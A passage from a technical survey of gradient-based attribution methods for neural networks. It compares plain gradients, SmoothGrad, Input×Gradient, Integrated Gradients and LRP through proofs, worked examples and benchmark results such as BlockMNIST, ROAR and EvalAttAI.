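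In the four-term example, the two aims conflict. If feature 2 rises from 0 to 0.5, the score doesn't change. The gradient, (−1, 0), predicts this correctly, while BSM's (−1, −5), used as a rate, predicts a fall of 2.5. By the definition of Potyka and colleagues, the gradient is faithful and BSM is not. But someone who wants to know how to change the label needs to know about feature 2, to which the gradient assigns zero. Wang and colleagues recognise this distinction, and chose the box measures partly because Infidelity and similar tests mainly evaluate whether a method attributes the score correctly.

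The nearest boundary point also depends on the distance measure, so changing a feature's unit can change which point is nearest. For photographs, the nearest point is usually an adversarial example, in which tiny changes to many pixels alter the label. The normal to the boundary at that point accurately describes a weakness of the model, but a user may not learn much from it about how the object in the picture led to the prediction.

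### Smoothing the score

Unlike adversarial training, SmoothGrad smooths the gradients without changing the model. Two sets of proofs limit how fast the smoothed gradients can change. Theorem 1 of *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* first limits the plain gradient's rate of change to a multiple of L, where L is an upper bound on how much the score changes per unit of distance near x.

That limit can't hold for arbitrarily close inputs. The function f(x) = sin(ωx)/ω never has a slope above 1, so L is 1, but its gradient changes at a rate of up to ω, and ω can be arbitrarily large. The argument works only for inputs a fixed distance δ apart. Two gradients of length at most L differ by at most 2L, so the change per unit of distance is at most 2L/δ.

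Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues show that if |f| never exceeds F, SmoothGrad with noise σ changes by at most 2F/σ² per unit of distance the input moves, however far it moves. They conclude that this limit is lower than the plain gradient's when σ > √(δF/L). Both limits are worst cases, so a lower one doesn't guarantee that SmoothGrad is more stable on every input.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, use the length of the gradient instead of the size of the score. If the gradient's length is at most G everywhere, they give the limit

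‖SmoothGrad(y) − SmoothGrad(x)‖ ≤ (G / 2σ)·‖y − x‖

The constant should be √(2/π), about 0.80, instead of ½. For f(x) = |x|, the gradient has length 1 and SmoothGrad equals 2Φ(x/σ) − 1, whose slope at zero is about 0.80/σ, above the stated limit of 0.50/σ. The correction doesn't change the main conclusion that doubling the noise halves the limit and the number of features doesn't affect it. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that a version of LIME that fits a linear model to Gaussian samples has the same expected output as SmoothGrad, so the limit applies to it too.

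These limits apply to the exact average over the noise. In practice, one averages the gradients at a finite number of noisy copies of the input, and on a ReLU network this average still jumps whenever a copy crosses into another activation region. With n copies, the average jumps by 1/n of the change in that copy's gradient, so using more copies makes the jumps smaller.

Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues also propose a way to train smoother models. Since low curvature keeps the gradient stable, their smooth surface regularisation adds a penalty on the largest eigenvalue of an approximate Hessian of the training loss, which is the curvature in the most curved direction:

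H ≈ W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ

The columns of W are the gradients of the logits, and p is the vector of class probabilities. The logits of a ReLU network have no curvature inside an activation region, so the curvature in this formula comes from the softmax. The penalty doesn't directly measure how much the logits' gradients change at the borders between regions.

Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues found that this training made attributions more stable against deliberate attacks on nearly all measures on CIFAR-10, with results comparable to adversarial training and sometimes better. Without retraining, SmoothGrad was more stable than the plain gradient and IG on most measures. An input change designed to alter the plain gradient also altered IG, and it affected IG more than it affected SmoothGrad. IG averages gradients along a path, while SmoothGrad averages them over the neighbourhood of the input.

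Smoothing the gradient before multiplying it by the input reduces only one of the two sources of change in Input×Gradient. With the corrected SmoothGrad limit, the product changes per unit of distance by at most

G + 0.80·G·max|xᵢ| / σ

The first G is the direct effect of the new input values, and more noise doesn't lower it. The second part of the limit falls as σ grows but rises with the largest input value. For G = 1 and σ = 0.15, the limit is about 6.3 for pixels between 0 and 1, and about 267 for a table that contains a value of 50. The limit for SmoothGrad without the input factor is 5.3 in both cases.

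## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Nobody knows in advance which pixels an ordinary image classifier uses, so researchers usually can't tell whether an attribution is right. Some therefore generate the data themselves, so that they know which features determine the label, or wire the network so that some inputs can't affect the output. They can also randomize a network's weights and check whether its attributions change.

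These designs have limits. A network can fit its data imperfectly, so knowing how the data arose doesn't establish what the network learned. Cutting connections guarantees that some inputs have no influence, but it doesn't determine how to divide the credit among the others. Most artificial test cases also have one cue in a known place, while photographs contain many overlapping and correlated cues, so a method can pass these tests and still mislead on a photograph.

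### Known effects in tabular data

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generated tables of data from formulas and trained networks to predict the outcome. Their introductory example is

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

X₁ and X₂ follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, X₃ is spread evenly between −1 and 2, and X₄ is either 0 or 1. Koenen and Wright sort attribution methods into four groups. The table shows the scores that the first method in each row would give if the network had learned the formula perfectly. The true effects are 3 for X₂ and 2.25 for X₃.

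| Group | Methods | X₂ = 3 | X₃ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-sensitive | Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | 1 | 3 |
| Fixed-reference | Input×Gradient, LRP | 3 | 4.5 |
| Reference-based, zero baseline | IG, DeepLIFT | 3 | 2.25 |
| Reference-based, mean baseline | IG, DeepLIFT | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley-based | Expected gradients, DeepSHAP | 1 | 1.25 |

Expected gradients averages IG over many baselines drawn from the data, and DeepSHAP does the same with DeepLIFT. Both therefore measure a feature's effect relative to its average effect.

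In the trained network, the pure gradient was close to 1 for X₁, X₂ and X₄ in every row, whether X₂ was 0.5 or 3. Koenen and Wright conclude that pure gradients are unsuitable for measuring individual effects.

They then ran larger simulations with 12 features and 200 trained networks per setting. The outcome was again a sum of separate effects, some linear, some piecewise linear and some with sudden jumps. For each feature, they calculated the correlation between its true effects and its attributions over 1,000 test rows. Correlation is unaffected by shifts and changes of scale, so although Input×Gradient's 4.5 for X₃ is twice the true effect, the doubling doesn't lower the correlation, because 2x² correlates perfectly with x².

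For continuous features, the correlations for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad varied widely around zero. When the effect is linear, this follows from the measure. The true slope is constant, so the gradient varies only through errors in the network's fit, and there is no reason to expect those errors to correlate with the effect. Koenen and Wright reject gradients as ground truth for contributions, and contributions are likewise unsuitable as ground truth for gradients.

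Among the input-contribution methods, Input×Gradient and epsilon-LRP came close to the true effects when these were linear, but did much worse and varied more when they weren't. As with saturation, Input×Gradient leaves out a jump that lies between the baseline and the input, while IG includes it. IG, DeepLIFT and the Shapley-based methods tracked the true effects in all the settings if the data were centred on zero or the baseline was the feature's mean. With a zero baseline and uncentred data, their correlations fell as the effects became more complex.

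The ranking changed when Koenen and Wright tested whether the methods could identify which features affect the outcome. Only ten of their 20 features did, and they counted how many of those ten were among the ten largest absolute attributions in each row. The plain gradient separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones almost perfectly for linear and categorical effects, and did very well on non-linear effects even with little training data. IG and DeepLIFT with a mean baseline had clear weaknesses, and Input×Gradient generally did worse. One version of DeepSHAP was the most reliable overall and beat the pure gradients on non-linear effects with large samples.

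When an important feature has a value close to the baseline, its contribution is close to zero. Suppose that a relevant feature has a slope of 1 and a value of 0.02, while an irrelevant one has a slope of 0.05 left over from imperfect training and a value of 1. Their contributions are 0.02 and 0.05, so the irrelevant feature ranks higher. Their gradients are 1 and 0.05, which puts them in the right order. Both scores are accurate for this row, but only the gradient ranks the features by their importance in general.

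The simulations included no interactions or correlated features, and all the networks were fully connected. The right answers also describe the simulated data rather than what the networks learned. For effects with jumps, the networks explained only about 60 per cent of the variation in the outcome. Some of the rest is noise that no model could predict, but the networks may also have learned the jumps inaccurately. An attribution faithful to such a network would score lower for reproducing its errors.

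### BlockMNIST

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tests the assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more to a prediction. Its BlockMNIST images consist of two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The null block contains a square crossed by diagonal lines, regardless of the label. The two blocks are equally likely to be on top.

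A ResNet-18 and a fully connected network both reached 99.99 per cent accuracy on new images. Blanking the null block left almost every prediction unchanged, yet the gradients highlighted both that block and the digit. In adversarially trained versions of the same networks, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues call this fault feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image also highlights places where the informative feature appears in other images. To check this explanation, they trained networks on BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always in the upper block. The gradients of ordinary networks then highlighted only the digit.

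The gradient can still be correct as a rate of change when there is leakage. A network trained on BlockMNIST has to recognise digits in both blocks, so adding digit-like strokes to the null block could change its score. A network trained on BlockMNIST-Top never had to recognise digits in the lower block, and its accuracy fell to about 55 per cent, close to chance, when the digit was there. Small gradients in that block describe the network correctly. Shah and colleagues accept that leakage seems natural in hindsight, but warn that a user could take the highlighted null block as a reason for the prediction.

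They also proved that leakage occurs in a simpler setting. In its simplest version, each input has ten coordinates. One of the first five is +1 or −1, the other nine are 0, and the label is the sign of the nonzero coordinate. For a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width, at least one classifier with the largest possible margin has a gradient of equal size at the first five coordinates and zero at the last five. Networks with 10,000 hidden units showed the same pattern after ordinary training. After adversarial training against changes of up to 0.35 per coordinate, the gradient was large only at the nonzero coordinate.

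Two simple functions illustrate the difference. The first adds up the five coordinates. The second moves each coordinate towards zero by 0.35, sets any that were within 0.35 of zero to zero, and then adds them up. The table uses an input whose second coordinate is +1, and the worst attack lowers every coordinate by 0.35.

| Function | Gradient, first five coordinates | Input×Gradient | Score | Score after the worst attack |
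|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | −0.75 |
| Sum ignoring small values | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The attack changes the label of the plain sum because five small changes add up to more than the signal. The other function ignores small changes at the empty positions, so its label stays the same and its gradient there is zero. This fits the evidence that adversarial training alters the gradient by altering the decision boundary, although Shah and colleagues leave open exactly how adversarial training reduces leakage in larger networks.

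Input×Gradient removes the leakage from the plain sum only because the empty positions contain exact zeros. The null block in BlockMNIST contains visible lines, so multiplying by the input doesn't zero it out. Shah and colleagues didn't test Input×Gradient, but they did test IG, LRP, SmoothGrad, occlusion and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass. All five highlighted the null block on ordinary networks, but none did on adversarially trained networks or on BlockMNIST-Top.

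The occlusion result raises the question of whether the null block is entirely irrelevant, as the answer key assumes. Occlusion records actual changes in the score, so covering parts of the block must have changed the score that these methods explain, even though blanking the whole block almost never changed the label.

### DiffROAR

For real images, where the relevant pixels aren't known, Shah and colleagues used a test called DiffROAR, a form of removal with retraining. It compares the pixels that an attribution ranks highest with those it ranks lowest:

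DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with only the top k% of pixels − accuracy with only the bottom k%

They measured each accuracy by setting the other pixels to zero in every image, then training and testing a new network on the masked images. A random ranking scores 0 on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for predicting the label than those with the largest.

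The gradients of ordinary networks gave mixed results. For a fully connected network, scores were positive on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and no better than random on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, scores were negative when fewer than about 40 per cent of the pixels were kept. Adversarially trained networks did much better on all four datasets, and training against larger perturbations raised their scores further. The table gives approximate scores for three other architectures with 20 per cent of the pixels kept.

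| Architecture | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | −5% | 15% |
| Inception v3 | 2% | 15% |
| VGG11 | 1% | 15% |

DiffROAR measures how much information the pixels carry for a newly trained network. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this network may learn different features from the one that produced the attributions, which is why they also built BlockMNIST. They applied DiffROAR only to gradients, so their results don't rank pure gradients against input-contribution methods. One variant relevant to that comparison multiplies each pixel's gradient by the sign of the pixel's value, giving a score with the sign of Input×Gradient but the size of the gradient. On an ordinary ResNet-18, ranking pixels by this score did better than ranking them by the absolute gradient when fewer than half of the pixels remained.

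### Grids of photographs

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, controlled the network's connections as well as its inputs. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. They then asked each method to explain the score for the class of one photograph and measured

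L = positive attribution inside that photograph / positive attribution in the whole grid

A perfect method scores 1, and one that spreads its attribution evenly scores 0.25. Three versions of the test differ in which photographs can affect the score.

| Test | What can affect the score | Attribution to the other photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GridPG | All four photographs | May be correct |
| DiPart | The target photograph and nearby parts of the others | May be correct near the border |
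| DiFull | Only the target photograph | Certainly wrong |

GridPG (Grid Pointing Game) is an older test that runs a whole grid of photographs through the network. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, the ears of one may raise the score for the other, so an attribution that highlights both dogs may be faithful. DiFull prevents this by processing each photograph separately and giving each its own copy of the final classification layers. DiPart also uses separate classification layers, but runs the earlier layers over the whole grid, so some information crosses the borders between photographs.

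In DiFull and DiPart, two of the four photographs show the same class, so a method that highlights everything typical of that class will mark a photograph that can't have affected the score. Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients, did this.

The plain gradient, Input×Gradient and IG were all nearly perfect on DiFull. This was almost guaranteed, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero, both at the input and everywhere on IG's path. DiFull therefore can't rank these three, though it can expose an unfaithful method. Rao and colleagues also point out that it doesn't check whether the attributions inside the target photograph are correct.

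On GridPG, all three methods scored poorly at the pixel level. Positive attributions were almost as likely to fall on the wrong photographs as on the right one. The raw maps are therefore of little use for locating the evidence, but the low scores don't prove that the methods are unfaithful, since any photograph can affect the result.

When Rao and colleagues applied the methods to the activations of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels, Input×Gradient and IG improved and located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. The plain gradient didn't improve in the same way. In five of the seven networks tested, average pooling follows this layer and gives every position the same gradient, so the plain gradient's attribution is spread evenly. Multiplying by the activations restores the information about location. However, an attribution at the last convolutional layer explains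 only the small part of the network above it.

Rao and colleagues also tried blurring the pixel-level maps. The contributions of neighbouring pixels often have opposite signs, and blurring adds them together. On VGG19, blurring greatly improved both Input×Gradient and IG, and the blurred IG maps outperformed Grad-CAM at the last layer. On ResNets, it helped IG but not Input×Gradient.

They suspected batch normalisation, which ResNets use and their VGG19 didn't. It centres the activations around zero, so the sign of a contribution no longer shows whether the feature was present. The biases carry that information instead. When they tested a VGG19 with batch normalisation, blurring no longer helped Input×Gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret likewise found that batch normalisation creates large implicit biases, which Input×Gradient leaves out.

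### How LRP's result depends on its rules

LRP was the best method on GridPG and scored highly even at the pixel level, but only with certain rules. Rao and colleagues tested several values of γ for the gamma rule in the convolutional layers. This rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before distributing the relevance. It is the same as the epsilon rule at γ = 0 and approaches the z⁺ rule, which ignores negative contributions, as γ grows without limit.

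Take a unit with a relevance of 1 whose inputs contribute 3 and −2. The rules divide the relevance as follows.

| γ | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (epsilon rule) | 3 | −2 |
| 0.01 | 2.94 | −1.94 |
| 0.25 | 2.14 | −1.14 |
| Unlimited (z⁺ rule) | 1 | 0 |

With γ at 0.01 or below, LRP was as poor as Input×Gradient at locating the right photograph. With higher values, including the commonly used 0.25, it did well on both VGG19 and ResNet-152. Rao and colleagues explain that suppressing negative contributions preserves the signs of the attributions at the last layer, where the epsilon rule already does well. The pixel-level map then largely repeats the last layer's result and omits the negative evidence in the layers below. This omission doesn't lower the score, because only positive attributions are counted.

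The z⁺ rule also depends on how the network computes its output. Rao and colleagues added a layer to a DiFull network with two extra units, which summed the activations from the disconnected photographs with opposite signs. The two sums cancelled, so the output never changed. Suppose the target photograph contributes 2 to a unit and the extra units contribute 1,000 and −1,000. The total is still 2, but the z⁺ rule counts only positive contributions, so it assigns 1,000/1,002 of the relevance, or 99.8 per cent, to photographs that can't affect the result. When Rao and colleagues ran LRP on such a network, nearly all the attribution moved to the disconnected photographs.

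This change doesn't affect pure gradients, Input×Gradient or IG, because they depend only on the function that the network computes. LRP's strong results on GridPG are therefore specific to certain LRP rules and don't generalize to all input-contribution methods. Those rules achieve the results partly by discarding some of the network's computation.

### Scrambled weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that needs no specially built dataset. An attribution that describes what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the trained weights of an Inception v3 classifier with random ones, one block of layers at a time from the output down to the input. After each of the 17 steps, they compared the new attribution map with the original. They also tested smaller networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

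The plain gradient map changed as the weights did, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. The results for Input×Gradient and IG depended on how the maps were compared. In their maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible with several blocks randomised. The maps also stayed similar on three numerical measures: the rank correlation of absolute values, structural similarity and a comparison of edge directions. The rank correlation of signed values, however, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. On Inception v3, this correlation followed the same curve for the plain gradient, Input×Gradient and IG.

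The input factor accounts for this difference. The photograph stays the same while the gradient changes, and for Input×Gradient

log|xᵢgᵢ| = log|xᵢ| + log|gᵢ|

Suppose that the old and new gradients are independent of each other and of the image. Let V_x and V_g be the variances of the two terms on the right across the pixels. The correlation between the logarithms of the old and new maps is then

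V_x / (V_x + V_g)

If brightness and gradient size vary equally on this scale, the correlation is 0.5, even though the two gradients are unrelated. For the signed maps, the expected correlation is 0, because the new gradient is equally likely to have the same sign as the old one or the opposite sign. The outline is strongest in images such as MNIST digits, where the background is exactly zero. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied fixed images by random vectors and likewise found that the image's structure dominated the product.

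In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Such a network performs at chance on new images, so its attributions should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad changed substantially. Input×Gradient and IG changed too, especially in sign, but the shape of the digit remained visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for those of a properly trained network.

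Pure gradients can also highlight structure unrelated to what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 convolutional filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are on. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges stand out even when the filter's weights are random.

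### What counts as a changed map

Later papers often cite the randomisation tests as evidence against the input-contribution methods. Shah and colleagues write that Input×Gradient and IG do not change when the weights or labels are randomised. Adebayo and colleagues, who ran the tests, judge these two methods less harshly. They report that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass, and that guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM fail. For Input×Gradient and IG, they report a conflict between how the maps look and how they rank the pixels.

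A faithful contribution map should also keep part of the outline, because a pixel at its baseline value contributes nothing whether the network is trained or random. The weights determine the size and sign of each remaining pixel's contribution, and the signed correlation shows that these did change. The test is therefore stronger evidence against displaying their output as absolute values in a heatmap than against the methods themselves.

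*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of the weight test also depends on the classification task and the distribution of the data. In an ordinary photograph, the object that determines the label is often also the most prominent shape, so a map that merely traces edges can resemble a correct one. The experiments used purpose-built images with several objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape. One network was trained to recognise the digit and another the shape. On these tasks, the maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked clearly different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, and the plain gradient both passed, so the modified test gave no reason to prefer either.

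## Tests that remove or alter inputs of trained models

Ordinary photographs have no known correct attribution to compare against, so most researchers change the input and record how the trained model's output changes. Removal tests replace some features with a neutral value, while a newer test, EvalAttAI, shifts every feature slightly. These tests have given opposite rankings of pure gradients and input-contribution methods, in one case on the same networks.

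### The fill value in deletion tests

A deletion test replaces pixels with a fill value, such as the average colour, in order of attribution, and measures the area under the class-probability curve. When the most relevant pixels are removed first, a smaller area is better. Some tests remove the least relevant pixels first, and a larger area is better because the prediction should survive their loss. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least relevant pixels first and replaces them with the average of each colour channel. It records the probability at 128 levels up to 90 per cent removal and includes only images that the network classified correctly.

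The fill value alone can determine which method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove this for linear models in *Back to the Baseline*. Setting feature i to a value cᵢ lowers a linear score by wᵢ(xᵢ − cᵢ), so the best ranking sorts the features by this product. When the fill value is zero, this product is the feature's contribution, so Input×Gradient, occlusion and IG with a zero baseline are all optimal. In the investment example, first removing the investment with the larger contribution leaves $10,000 of capital, compared with $105,000 after first removing the one with the larger gradient.

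The result changes if the test adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each chosen feature. The average change in the score is then wᵢ/2, which doesn't depend on the feature's value. Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal for this fill. (Their proof has a sign error. Adding a positive number to a feature with a positive weight raises the score, so the order that lowers it fastest is the reverse of the gradient's. The claim holds if the test subtracts the noise.)

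The deletion ranking of attribution methods also changes with the fill in deep networks. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with fills that included noise, constant colours, local averages and shuffled pixels.

An attribution method can also score well because it performs the same operation as the test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of setting features to zero, should in theory be the upper bound on deletion and insertion tests that record changes in probability. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method directly on the deletion and insertion metrics.

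### Masked images and the training data

A photograph with half its pixels replaced with grey is unlike the images a network was trained on. If the prediction collapses, the network may have lost information it needed, or it may respond unpredictably to such images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) measured how large the second effect can be. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68 per cent of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, but only 0.5 per cent after they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the information needed for the task was still there.

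*AttributionLab* (2023) checked these tests in a controlled setting where the correct attributions are known. Insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-n agreed much less with the correct attributions when removed inputs were replaced with a value that did not occur in training.

Changing the fill doesn't easily solve the problem. Picard and colleagues found that fills which removed more information also moved images further from the training data. Insertion gave more stable rankings than deletion on the ResNet-50, but about 80 per cent of its score came from images far outside the training data. Even an image made entirely of fill often received a confident prediction.

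Realistic fills also have a weakness, which is that they can put back the evidence that was deleted. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generative model will replace the deleted snow with more snow.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measure how much fine spatial detail an attribution loses because the method explains a smoothed substitute for the network. Their test does not remove any inputs. The plain gradient is the reference, so it has no loss by definition.

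### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' solution is to retrain the network. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), computes an attribution map for every training and test image. It replaces the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the average colour, trains a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. If the attribution is good, accuracy should drop steeply.

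They repeated each training run five times on each of three datasets: ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). For comparison, they ranked pixels at random and with a Sobel filter, which detects edges without using the network.

The plain gradient, IG and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking, and mostly did worse, on all three datasets. With 90 per cent of the pixels replaced, the best and worst of the three differed by only 3.6 to 5.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

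Hooker and colleagues then computed each attribution e on 15 noisy copies of the image and combined the results in three ways.

| Variant | Score for each pixel | Compared with random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Mean of e | No better |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | Mean of e² | Far better |
| VarGrad | Variance of e | Far better |

If a pixel's gradient is +3 on one noisy copy of an image and −3 on another, SmoothGrad gives it 0, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both give it 9. The mean of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so the two variants give nearly the same result when the mean is small, as it was for many images. Hooker and colleagues observed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so removing scattered pixels leaves much of that information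 in place.

Squaring a map without averaging raised the results slightly above random. Squaring doesn't change the order of absolute values, so the improvement suggests that Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels in the unsquared maps by signed value. A signed ranking puts strongly negative pixels last, although they may be as informative to a retrained network as strongly positive ones.

ROAR provides little evidence about the input factor. Hooker and colleagues didn't test Input×Gradient, and they used a black image as the IG baseline but replaced removed pixels with the average colour. A black pixel therefore received an IG score of 0, although replacing it changed the image. The best variants used the plain gradient on ImageNet and Food-101, and guided backpropagation on Birdsnap.

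### What retraining measures

ROAR shares DiffROAR's limitation that the retrained network may use different features from the original one. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer noted that ROAR therefore defines importance by what a retrained classifier can still use. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model changes, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed features were very likely informative to the original network too.

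If accuracy doesn't drop, the result is ambiguous. Suppose two pixels carry the same information and the original network uses only one of them. A correct attribution ranks that pixel first and the other last. A network retrained without the first pixel can use the other and remain just as accurate, so ROAR scores the attribution poorly even though it is correct.

Hooker and colleagues' own validation example illustrates the problem. They generated 16 features from the formula

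x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

where z, η and ε are random and the label depends on whether z is positive. Only four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features carry z. They trained a linear model and removed the other twelve features first, as the worst possible ranking would. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it didn't fall until 75 per cent of the features were gone, and Hooker and colleagues conclude that only ROAR correctly identified the ranking as bad.

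However, the twelve features were useful to the original model. The term dη affects all 16 features and is roughly ten times as large as the signal from z, so a linear model can use the twelve to estimate η and subtract it. Removing them disables this correction, so the early fall in accuracy in the deletion test correctly shows that the original model relies on them. A retrained model can instead cancel η by comparing the four informative features with each other, which is why ROAR also correctly shows that the twelve aren't needed to make predictions from these data.

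Retraining also introduces a way for the mask to reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse this with mutual information, I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For an altered image x′, a class C and a mask M,

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The test should measure I(x′; C | M), the class information in the remaining pixels. I(M; C) is the class information in the shape of the mask. I(M; C | x′) is the class information the mask adds when the altered image is already known, and it is zero if the mask is visible in that image.

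Suppose a network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, and an attribution marks exactly the object's pixels. Once the object is removed, the remaining pixels contain no class information, but the position of the hole shows which side the object was on. The three terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits, so a retrained network can classify every image correctly, and ROAR gives a perfect attribution the worst possible score. A random mask reveals nothing about the class, which may help explain why real attributions did worse than random ones.

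Rong and colleagues propose ROAD (RemOve And Debias), which replaces the removed pixels with noisy interpolated values that make the mask hard to recognise. It doesn't retrain the model, which saves up to 99 per cent of the computation. Earlier retraining tests ranked IG and two averaged versions of it differently depending on whether the most or least relevant pixels were removed first, while ROAD ranked them consistently in both orders.

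### Adding the attribution to the image

Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, object both to masking, because it creates unfamiliar images, and to retraining, because it replaces the model. Their test removes nothing. It adds a scaled copy of the attribution map a to the image, again and again:

xₛ₊₁ = xₛ + 0.1·a

After removing or altering inputs, researchers measure how far the model's accuracy falls and treat a steeper fall as a sign of greater faithfulness. For comparison, they repeat the test with random noise in place of the attribution map.

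They ran the test on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, using three networks: an ordinary ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, which represents its weights as probability distributions. They call the last two robust, but neither is adversarially trained. Of the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Input×Gradient, IG, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, only the first two consistently beat random noise.

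They also ran deletion and insertion tests on the same CIFAR-10 networks, ranking pixels by attribution size and using the average colour as fill. The table gives each method's rank out of six on the ordinary, noise-trained and Bayesian networks, in that order.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | EvalAttAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 5, 6, 2 | 2, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 4 | 1, 2, 2 |
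| Input×Gradient | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 3, 2 | 3, 4, 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1, 2, 1 | 6, 6, 5 | 4, 5, 5 |

Integrated Gradients ranked first or second on deletion and near the bottom on the other two tests. Every method except Grad-CAM beat random on deletion, but only Grad-CAM did on insertion. Nielsen and colleagues see this contradiction as a reason to distrust both removal tests.

EvalAttAI, however, favours sensitivity over contribution by construction. For a small step ε, adding a map changes the score by about

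f(x + εa) − f(x) ≈ ε·Σᵢ aᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ

Among all attribution maps a of the same length, the sum is largest when a points along the gradient. In the investment example, moving a distance of one dollar along the gradient raises the final capital by $10.05, while moving the same distance along the contributions raises it by $1.99. The contributions are exact, but they measure how much each input added to the final capital, not which change would raise it most. Nielsen and colleagues expected the plain gradient to perform best because it doesn't modify the trained network, but neither do Input×Gradient and IG.

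The formula also multiplies every map by 0.1, so a map with larger values changes the image more unless all maps are first put on a common scale. For pixels between 0 and 1, Input×Gradient is never larger in magnitude than the plain gradient, which puts it at a disadvantage.

The fall in accuracy is also puzzling, because a small step along the gradient of the correct class's score raises that score. Accuracy could fall if the map contained absolute values or the gradient of the loss, or if the steps were too large for the linear approximation to hold. Nielsen and colleagues define their maps as gradients of a class score and don't explain the fall.

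### Removing features one at a time

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, reach the opposite conclusion about IG. They study time series, such as a hospital patient's measurements, and argue that earlier removal tests underestimated IG because removing inputs with positive and negative contributions together makes their effects cancel out.

For example, a model might add up four contributions of +4, −4, +1 and +1. The table compares three rankings when the test removes the top two features.

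| Ranking | Features removed | Change if removed together | Sum of changes, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| By absolute value | +4 and −4 | 0 | 8 |
| By signed value | +4 and +1 | 5 | 5 |
| Poor, but with matching signs | +1 and +1 | 2 | 2 |

Removing features together makes the absolute ranking look worse than a poor one, although it found the two strongest features. Jang and colleagues therefore remove the points one at a time, in order of absolute attribution, and add up the size of every change in the class probabilities. With x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the input after k removals, their Cumulative Prediction Difference (CPD) is

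CPD = Σₖ ‖F(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − F(x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾)‖₁

where F is the list of class probabilities and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. Higher is better.

The test used a network that predicts deaths among intensive-care patients in the MIMIC-III dataset and replaced removed inputs with zeros. Extrmask, ContraLSP and TimeX++ are recent methods designed for time series.

| Method | Predictions unchanged after removing 10% together (lower is better) | CPD over 50 points (higher is better) |
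|---|---|---|
| Extrmask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 98.1% | 0.013 |
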